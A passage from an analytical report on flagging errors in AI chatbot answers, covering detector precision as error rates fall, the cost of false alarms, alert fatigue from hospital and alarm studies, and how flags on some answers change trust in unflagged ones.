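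Readers also need a way to check what is marked. Kamei and colleagues' participants could open the documents that contained the answer, and the programmers could run tests. Bo and colleagues asked people not to use outside help, so readers who saw a marked word in a logic argument had nothing to check it against. The medical participants could search, but the questions were hard even with a search engine. One participant who reported checking carefully and feeling very confident got only half right.

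Blanchard and colleagues' review supports this explanation. They found that source citations and visible inconsistencies, which make checking easier, reduce reliance on wrong answers more dependably than other features of a response do. Explanations alone can increase reliance on both right and wrong answers.

The two successes relied on marks better than most products could offer, and on errors a reader could confirm within minutes. They are good evidence that accurate marks help, but not that today's detectors are accurate enough. A stronger test would put a probe's marks on a current model's natural mistakes, give readers links to sources, and count how many false claims readers accept with and without the marks.

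## What do false alarms cost?

A false flag makes a reader spend time checking a right answer, and frequent false flags may lead readers to stop checking. As models improve, a growing share of flags will be false, even if the detector works as well as before.

Take a detector with a hit rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 20%, used on 1,000 answers:

| Share of answers that are wrong | True flags | False flags | Precision |
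|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 140 | 160 | 46.7% |
| 10% | 70 | 180 | 28.0% |
| 5% | 35 | 190 | 15.6% |
| 2% | 14 | 196 | 6.7% |

The general formula is

precision = (h × e) ÷ (h × e + f × (1 − e))

where h is the hit rate, f is the false-alarm rate and e is the share of answers that are wrong. When e falls from 20% to 2%, there are 90% fewer errors but only 30% fewer flags, and 14 out of 15 flags are false. The detector's AUROC gives no hint of this because it doesn't depend on e. Computer security has had the same problem for decades. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) credits a researcher named Axelsson with showing that even accurate detectors produce too many false alarms when real attacks are rare.

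In practice, h and f will change as models improve. If models repeat most of their remaining errors in every sample, sampling methods' hit rate will fall and precision will drop even faster. If newer models' confidence gets better at flagging the remaining errors, as it did between two versions of Claude Opus, precision will drop more slowly.

Checkers for made-up citations show how large the effect can be. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *HALLMARK*, tested them on a mix of real and faulty references. More than half of the references were faulty, and about 87% of Claude Opus 4.7's flags were correct. The last column shows what precision would be if only 2% were faulty, which is a more realistic figure:

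| Checker | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Precision at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 5% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91% | 15% | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 84% | 41% | 4% |
| GPT-5.1 with database searches | 97% | 48% | 4% |
| Rule-based checker, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 4% | 35% |

Database searches helped GPT-5.1 find more faulty references but also caused more false alarms, because the model tended to flag a reference as soon as one search found no match. Most of the models also flagged too many real papers published after their training data ended. The last row shows a best case for the rule-based checker, because the researchers developed it alongside the test.

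A person has to review every flagged reference before anyone accuses an author of inventing a source, so the false-alarm rate largely determines the workload. The machine-learning conference ICLR ran an automated reference checker in 2026 and reported a significant false-alarm rate.

### When a flag is worth showing

A flag that is usually false can still be worth showing if checking is quick and the error would be expensive. On average, it helps if

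p × c × L > k

Checking a flagged answer is worthwhile when p × c × L > k, where p is the chance that the answer is wrong, c is the chance that checking finds the error, L is the loss avoided by finding it, and k is the cost of checking. The break-even precision is therefore k ÷ (c × L).

Suppose a check takes one minute, has a 50% chance of catching an error if there is one, and saves 30 minutes for each error caught. The break-even precision is then 1 ÷ (0.5 × 30) = 6.7%, the same as the precision in the last row of the first table. With the model in that row, a reader would spend 210 minutes checking 210 flags, find 7 of the 14 flagged errors and save 210 minutes. With the model that is wrong 20% of the time, the reader would spend 300 minutes and save 2,100.

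The break-even precision depends heavily on how much time an undetected error would waste. It is only 0.3% if the error would waste ten hours, but if the error would waste two minutes, even a flag that is always right would only break even.

This calculation leaves out the risk that a false flag makes a reader discard a correct answer, as the word marks in Bo and colleagues' experiment may have done. If a false flag has a 5% chance of causing this, and replacing the discarded answer takes 30 minutes, the break-even precision rises from 6.7% to 15%.

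The rule also assumes that people check every flag they see, which they may not do if most flags are false.

### Too many alerts or too many wrong ones?

Much of the evidence on how people treat frequent warnings comes from hospitals, where software alerts doctors when they prescribe drugs that may interact. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies and estimated that clinicians override 79.8% of these alerts. Override rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%.

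Doctors can override an alert without ignoring it, so these figures don't mean that they ignore four alerts out of five. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) reports that doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 92.2% of 7,098 alerts. The most common reasons they gave were that they would monitor the patient as recommended (33%) or adjust the dose as recommended (27%). Some may have picked a reason just to dismiss the alert, but others had presumably read it and decided to go ahead cautiously.

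Many overrides also seem to be correct. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* covers 38,409 alerts that a hospital's software rated "very severe". Doctors overrode 88.2% of them, and pharmacists who reviewed overrides recommended a change in only 3.2% of cases. Almost half of the alerts were about a single combination of two kinds of blood thinner. But the share of inappropriate overrides varies between hospitals, from 3.2% to over 90% in the studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed.

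Doctors could override alerts for two different reasons, though people often call both alert fatigue. They may get more alerts than they have time to consider, or they may have learned that most alerts are irrelevant. Showing fewer alerts would help with the first problem, but the second requires more accurate ones. Someone can also discount alerts without feeling tired of them. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, an interviewee who considered the alerts ineffective said "we don't rely on those alerts, so there's no fatigue involved there".

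In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tried to separate possible causes of alert fatigue. They analyzed three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York, including almost 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccines and screening tests. For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder. They were also 10% less likely to accept one for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient. The number of patients they saw had no detectable effect.

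The first result suggests that the number of alerts matters, and the second suggests that their usefulness matters too, since a repeated reminder rarely contains anything new. Both results are only correlations, and the researchers could not check which reminders were appropriate.

They found little evidence that clinicians simply got used to alerts over time. Acceptance fell after an early peak for only one of six new reminders, and that one was about flu vaccines, which many patients had probably had elsewhere by then. But in an earlier trial that they cite, doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

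### When most alarms are false

People tend to ignore alarms after many false ones, which is known as the cry-wolf effect. Experiments can isolate the effect of false alarms by varying how often an alarm is right.

In *Human Probability Matching Behavior In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (1995), 138 students worked on a demanding task in which 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. About 90% of the students responded to roughly the same share of alarms as they expected to be true. This is a poor strategy for someone who can't tell which alarms are true. When 25% are true, responding to a random quarter of them is right 62.5% of the time, while ignoring them all is right 75% of the time. Responding to a random quarter also misses three quarters of the real emergencies.

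Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, tested what happens when people can check. In four experiments, 256 people controlled the quality of containers in a simulated chemical plant while doing other tasks. The alarm always had a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 40%. By changing how many containers were faulty, the researchers made 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the alarms true. These are the results when only 10% were true:

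| People in the experiment | Could they check an alarm? | Usual response when 10% of alarms were true |
|---|---|---|
| 56 | No | Ignored it (acted on about 16% by the second half) |
| 80 | Yes, in about 8 seconds | Checked it |
| 60 | Yes, in about 14 seconds | Checked it |
| 60 | Yes, but with an additional task to do | Ignored it |

People in the first experiment ignored alarms because the alarms were usually wrong, not because there were too many. Based on the hit and false-alarm rates, about 42 of every 100 containers set off an alarm when 10% of alarms were true, compared with about 73 when 90% were true. People responded least when alarms were least frequent.

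Letting people check alarms almost eliminated the cry-wolf effect, but checking took time away from other work. When at most half of the alarms were true, people who could check completed an average of 60.5 orders in another task, compared with 74.7 for people who couldn't. But they judged almost all alarms correctly when few were true (98% when one in ten was). When people had a third task to do, many went back to ignoring alarms.

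Some experiments find no cry-wolf effect. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* cites driving simulator studies in which people followed collision warnings about equally often regardless of the false-alarm rate. Its own participants ignored warnings whether or not the warnings were reliable.

Flags on a chatbot's answers are probably most like the alarms that people could check, since most readers can search the web. But Manzey and colleagues' participants worked with the alarms for less than an hour and got a definite answer within seconds, while a web search may take minutes and settle nothing. A chatbot user with other work to do is closer to the people in the last row of the table.

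### A fact-checker for cardiology answers

The most detailed count of false flags on AI answers comes from *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, November 2026). In the study, GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions from memory. A program split the answers into single claims, and a smaller model, GPT-4.1 mini, compared each claim with five passages from European heart guidelines. If GPT-4.1 mini judged that a passage contradicted the claim, GPT-5.4 rewrote that part of the answer.

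The researchers ran the system three times with each of four ways of finding passages, then checked all 606 claims that the smaller model had refuted:

| What the refuted claim really was | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A real error | 284 | 47% |
| Consistent with the guidelines | 235 | 39% |
| Correct according to another source | 50 | 8% |
| Based on a different version of the guideline | 37 | 6% |

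Precision was low, between 44.7% and 50.6% depending on how the system found passages, because few of the claims were wrong. The checker accepted more than 14,000 other claims, so it wrongly refuted only about 2% of the correct ones.

By the break-even rule, these flags would be well worth showing to a doctor. If a check finds half of the errors and each one found saves 30 minutes, a flag with 47% precision justifies about seven minutes of checking. The main danger was that the system acted on its flags without a person checking them. The checker mistakenly refuted 75 distinct claims that matched the guidelines, and in 15 cases the rewriting turned the claim into an error.

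The study covers one specialty, and a single doctor confirmed which claims were real errors. It also didn't test how readers respond to the flags.

No published study seems to have varied how often flags on AI answers are false alarms to see when readers stop checking, or to have followed people using such flags for weeks. The nearest evidence comes from single-session studies, such as Kamei and colleagues' test with flipped highlights.

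*Project Hermes* (2026) lasted 60 days, but it tested a system that predicts health problems from wearable sensors. The system asked users questions to check its predictions. About 0.8 signals a day triggered these questions in a migraine study, and users answered 78% of the questions. *Project Hermes* warns that response rates might fall over months or years.

Readers would probably learn to discount false flags faster if they found out which ones were false. People in Jones and colleagues' experiments needed such feedback to adjust to a bad AI adviser. Readers who check flagged answers get this feedback and may soon notice that most flags are false. If they then stop checking, they cannot tell whether the flags later improve.

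### Which remedies help?

The simplest remedy is a stricter threshold. Designers of alarms usually choose a loose one so as to miss few emergencies, as *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* explains. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, the detector from the first table could give these results on 1,000 answers of which 2% are wrong:

| False-alarm rate | Errors flagged (of 20) | All flags | Precision | Net time saved |
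|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 210 | 6.7% | 0 minutes |
| 10% | 11 | 109 | 10% | 51 minutes |
| 5% | 8 | 57 | 14% | 60 minutes |
| 1% | 3 | 13 | 26% | 37 minutes |

A false-alarm rate of about 5% is close to the best choice here. Stricter thresholds raise precision further but save less time because they miss too many errors. The break-even rule should therefore apply to each flag separately, so that an answer is flagged only if its own chance of being wrong is above 6.7%. This requires a well-calibrated score.

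Reducing the number of flags may not quickly restore readers' attention. Ancker and colleagues report that after one hospital switched off irrelevant drug alerts, its pharmacists still overrode 86% of alerts, down from 93%.

Graded flags keep the weaker warnings but mark them as weaker. A system could grade them by how many versions of a checker refute a claim. In the cardiology study, claims refuted by all four versions were real errors 56% of the time, compared with 26% for claims refuted by only one. A reader in a hurry could check only the claims that all four refuted. But a "severe" label won't help if most severe alerts are false too, as the hospital with 38,409 of them found. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* reviews graded alerts and other remedies in hospitals, but it describes only single-site studies showing that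 they are feasible.

Another option is to show flags only where a mistake would be serious. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends this for systems that detect impostors on calls, for example by checking callers only before a large money transfer. If fraud is more common on those calls, precision also rises. A chatbot's answers about drug doses may be no more error-prone than its answers about houseplants, so limiting flags to drug doses might not raise precision. It would still reduce the number of flags, and each correct flag would matter more.

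High stakes can justify flags that people won't act on. Under the rule, a ten-hour loss justifies showing flags even if only one in 300 is true, but Manzey and colleagues' busiest participants already ignored most alarms when one in ten was true. Warnings that are so rarely true need a very quick way to check them, such as a link to the exact line in a dosing table.

A second automated check is more promising because it can remove false flags while keeping most of the true ones. In the cardiology study, GPT-5.4 reviewed the smaller model's 606 refutations and upheld 383. Keeping only those would have raised precision from 47% to 61% and retained 82% of the real errors. The gain might be larger with a model from another company, because GPT-5.4 had written the answers and may have repeated some of its mistakes when reviewing them.

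## What do readers infer when an answer carries no flag?

Readers who see flags on some answers may conclude that the others have passed a check. This effect appears in most experiments with news headlines and labeled images, though it is usually small. Some extra trust in unflagged answers is justified, but readers can easily trust them too much, especially when the model is confidently wrong. No published experiment seems to have measured the effect directly on a chatbot's answers.

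### Warnings on false headlines

Pennycook, Bear and colleagues named the effect in *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020). In 2017 they showed 5,271 Americans 24 headlines formatted as Facebook posts, half of them false. One group saw no warnings. For the other group, half of the false headlines carried the warning "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers", which Facebook had introduced after the 2016 election. Participants rated how accurate each headline was.

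In a second experiment, 1,568 people who sometimes share political content said whether they would consider sharing each headline. The warning was much bolder, with "FALSE" stamped in red across the pictures of three quarters of the false headlines. Another group also saw "TRUE" stamped on three quarters of the true ones.

| Headlines | Rated accuracy (0 to 1) | Would share, FALSE stamps only | Would share, FALSE and TRUE stamps |
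|---|---|---|---|
| False, group without any marks | 0.220 | 29.8% | 29.8% |
| False, marked | 0.187 | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| False, unmarked | 0.229 | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| True, group without any marks | 0.530 | 40.9% | 40.9% |
| True, marked | – | – | 46.0% |
| True, unmarked | 0.542 | 44.5% | 35.2% |

Warnings reduced belief in the headlines that carried them and slightly raised belief in the rest. In both experiments, the rise was about a third as large as the drop. Adding TRUE stamps reversed the rise, probably because a missing stamp then suggested that nobody had checked the headline. Among people who saw only FALSE stamps, 38.3% thought that fact-checkers had verified the unmarked headlines, compared with 16.0% of those who saw both stamps.

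Warnings can therefore do more harm than good if they cover too few false headlines. Based on the figures in the table, they raise average belief in false headlines if fewer than about 21% carry a warning, and average willingness to share them if fewer than about 32% do. Pennycook and colleagues put the limit at about a third, but add that the effect may be weaker when people know that most headlines go unchecked. Some confidence signals flag a share of errors close to that limit. At a 10% false-alarm rate, the stated confidence of the two models in Shi and colleagues' routing study would catch about 27% and 34% of errors.

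### How much extra trust is justified

Pennycook and colleagues show mathematically that when only false headlines get marks, anyone who follows the rules of probability will trust the unmarked ones more, so this extra trust is not a fallacy. In their first experiment, half of all the headlines were true, but in the warning group 12 of the 18 unmarked ones were true. In the second, when only false headlines were stamped, 16 of the 20 unstamped ones were true. When true headlines were stamped too, only 4 of the 8 unstamped ones were true, so readers no longer had a reason to trust them more.

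The same calculation works for a chatbot. Suppose that 20% of 1,000 answers are wrong, and that a detector flags 60% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones:

| | Right | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 120 | 60% |
| Not flagged | 720 | 80 | 10% |
| All answers | 800 | 200 | 20% |

In general,

share of unflagged answers that are wrong = (1 − h) × e ÷ ((1 − h) × e + (1 − f) × (1 − e))

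where h, f and e are the hit rate, false-alarm rate and error rate, as before. A reader's trust should fall from 80% to 40% when an answer has a flag and rise from 80% to 90% when it has none. Someone who doubts the flagged answers but trusts the others no more than before will underestimate the model overall.

Readers are mistaken if they treat a missing flag as proof that an answer is right, because one in ten unflagged answers is still wrong. That error rate may be reason enough to check them. The one-minute check in the earlier example, which catches half of all errors, broke even at an error rate of 6.7%.

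Whether flags help depends on how much the reader checked before. If a detector flags 200 of 1,000 answers and those include 60 of the 100 errors, someone who used to check every answer and now checks only the flagged ones will catch 60 errors instead of 100, in a fifth of the time. Someone who used to check nothing will catch 60 instead of none. *HALT* (2026), which presents a token-probability detector, recommends that people in safety-critical settings review unflagged outputs too. It also warns against using detectors where people might take a low score as a guarantee that an answer is correct.

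### Where a missing flag means least

The 10% figure is an average, and the risk is much higher for some questions. Confidence signals tend to miss errors that a model repeats in every sample, so these errors are concentrated in the unflagged answers.

Suppose 120 of the 200 wrong answers vary between samples and the model repeats the other 80 every time. A detector that catches 90% of the varying errors and 15% of the repeated ones flags 108 + 12 = 120 errors, the same 60% hit rate as before. Of the 80 errors it misses, 68 are repeated, so repeated errors make up 85% of the unflagged errors, compared with 40% of all errors.

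For a question that invites a popular misconception, a missing flag may therefore mean almost nothing. Suppose the model gets half of such questions wrong, and the detector catches 15% of the wrong answers but still flags 10% of the correct ones. Then 49% of the unflagged answers are wrong, so a reader's trust in an unflagged answer should rise only from 50% to 51%. A reader who raises it by ten points, as the overall figures suggest, will be too confident.

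### Labels on AI-generated images

Newer studies test the same effect with labels on AI-generated images. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, showed 877 German Instagram users twelve posts and asked whether the events shown had really happened. Six of the posts had AI-generated or AI-altered images. For two of the three groups, three of these six images carried a label, either "AI-generated" or "Misleading".

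Both labels lowered ratings of the labeled images by about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. Ratings of unlabeled images rose by 0.019, about a fifth as much. The rise appeared larger for real photographs (0.024) than for unlabeled AI images (0.011), but the study was too small to establish that difference. If the difference is real, most of the extra trust was warranted.

*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two experiments with 11,044 people in which labels on some AI images made unlabeled content seem more authentic. But *It Works When It Works* found only limited evidence of this effect in a follow-up study of political images.

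People may also draw a conclusion that a label wasn't meant to support. An "AI-generated" label describes how someone made an image, not whether the claim beside it is true. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) asked 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union to judge claims in social media posts. Some posts paired a false claim with a real photograph, and others paired a true claim with an AI image. One group saw no labels, another saw correct labels, and a third saw some incorrect labels.

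In the two groups with labels, people were more likely to believe false claims that came with real photographs and less likely to believe true claims that came with AI images. They were better at rejecting false claims with AI images, but overall the labels made people slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones, equivalent to a fall in AUROC from about 0.63 to 0.61.

A flag based on a confidence signal depends on how strongly the model favors an answer, but readers may take the absence of a flag to mean that someone has checked the answer against a source.

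### From headlines to chatbots

The effect could be stronger for chatbot answers than for headlines, though its size is hard to predict. Fact-checkers can review only a few headlines, so readers have good reason to think an unmarked one is unchecked. An automated detector can score every answer, so an unflagged answer has passed its test, even if the test was weak. People also often ask chatbots about things they don't know, so they are less able to judge an unflagged answer for themselves.

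The implied truth effect, in which flagging some headlines makes the unflagged ones seem more accurate, may be weaker for chatbot answers or even reverse. One model writes all of a chatbot's answers, whereas headlines come from many publishers, so a flag on one claim may make readers doubt the others. In *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions*, people who had thought a faulty answer was accurate trusted the model less once scores exposed its errors.

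The experiments on chatbot flags don't show whether readers take unflagged claims to be true, because they measured other things. People agreed with the model more often when its medical answers had word-level marks. This could be an implied truth effect, but the experiment measured agreement with whole answers rather than belief in the unmarked words. Do and Geyer measured trust in the system, which can rise without readers believing any particular unmarked claim. A direct test would show two groups the same unflagged false claim and flag other claims for only one group.

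### A warning on every answer

A general warning avoids the problem because it leaves no answer unmarked. *Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024) tested one with 419 people, each of whom rated 18 GPT-3.5 answers to general-knowledge questions. Six were right, six contained a minor falsehood and six a major one. About half of the participants saw the warning "The responses may contain inaccurate information about people, places, or facts" on every answer.

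| | Right answers | Minor falsehoods | Major falsehoods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating (1 to 5), no warning | 3.98 | 3.29 | 2.56 |
| Average rating, with warning | 4.00 | 3.13 | 2.30 |
| Share rated inaccurate, no warning | – | 25.3% | 48.4% |
| Share rated inaccurate, with warning | – | 31.8% | 57.4% |

The warning lowered the ratings of false answers but had no detectable effect on the ratings of correct ones. The earlier formula for a mark's benefit predicts no gain from putting a warning on every answer, but it assumes that readers have no other way to judge. Here the warning probably prompted people to use what they already knew.

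That only works if readers know something useful, and some of these errors were easy to see. In one set of answers, the correct one described something as white, the minor falsehood gave it a "pale violet hue", and the major falsehood called it "a brilliant shade of neon green". Nahar and colleagues also note that their participants may have been better than most people at telling truth from falsehood. Even with the warning, participants recognized fewer than a third of the minor falsehoods, and the warning did not make them less willing to share false answers.

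General warnings have had worse results in other studies. *A Comparative Evaluation of Interventions Against Misinformation* (2022) cites research in which such warnings lowered belief in true headlines as well as false ones. Bo and colleagues' general reminder helped on only one of their two tasks. Nahar and colleagues' participants also saw the warning for only about 15 minutes, while regular chatbot users see one every day and may stop noticing it.

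A designer could combine selective flags with a standing reminder that unflagged answers may be wrong too. No one has tested whether the reminder would keep readers from trusting those answers too much.

### What to show on unflagged text

The remedy that worked for headlines was to mark verified ones as well. A chatbot would need a separate check for this, such as a search for supporting sources, because every unflagged answer has already passed the confidence test. Suppose that such a check confirms 500 of the 720 right answers that had no flag, and mistakenly confirms 5 of the 80 wrong ones:

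| Mark | Answers | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 200 | 120 | 60% |
| Checked | 505 | 5 | 1% |
| None | 295 | 75 | 25% |

An unmarked answer is now more likely to be wrong than the average answer, so readers should trust it less than they would if no answers were marked. This is useful if readers understand it, but they will also doubt the 220 right answers that the search could not confirm, just as people became less willing to share true headlines without a stamp.

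"Checked" marks have to be accurate, because readers who see one may stop looking for errors. One of Warren and colleagues' interviewees already took high confidence to mean "you double-checked, you verified". The highlights in *HoT* had a similar drawback, although they helped people with limited time recognize right answers.

A designer could also state how often the detector fails. "Misses 40% of errors" is correct for the detector in the example, but a reader could take it to mean that 40% of unflagged answers are wrong. "About one in ten unflagged answers is wrong" gives readers the figure they need. That overall figure would still mislead them on questions that invite misconceptions, where the true figure could be close to one in two, so the designer should measure it separately for different kinds of questions.

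A display can also make unchecked text look different from checked text. Participants in Do and colleagues' experiments preferred a design that colored every phrase by its score, which left no unmarked text for readers to interpret. A designer could add a neutral color, such as gray, for claims the system has not checked against any source. Green would then need to mean that a source supports the claim, not just that the model was confident.

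When a system hides doubtful text, everything left appears to have passed its check. Before their experiment, Do and Geyer asked six people how an answer should look after a system removes its doubtful parts. Most preferred a small, unobtrusive "[..]" in each gap. This marker shows that something is missing, but not whether the remaining text is right.
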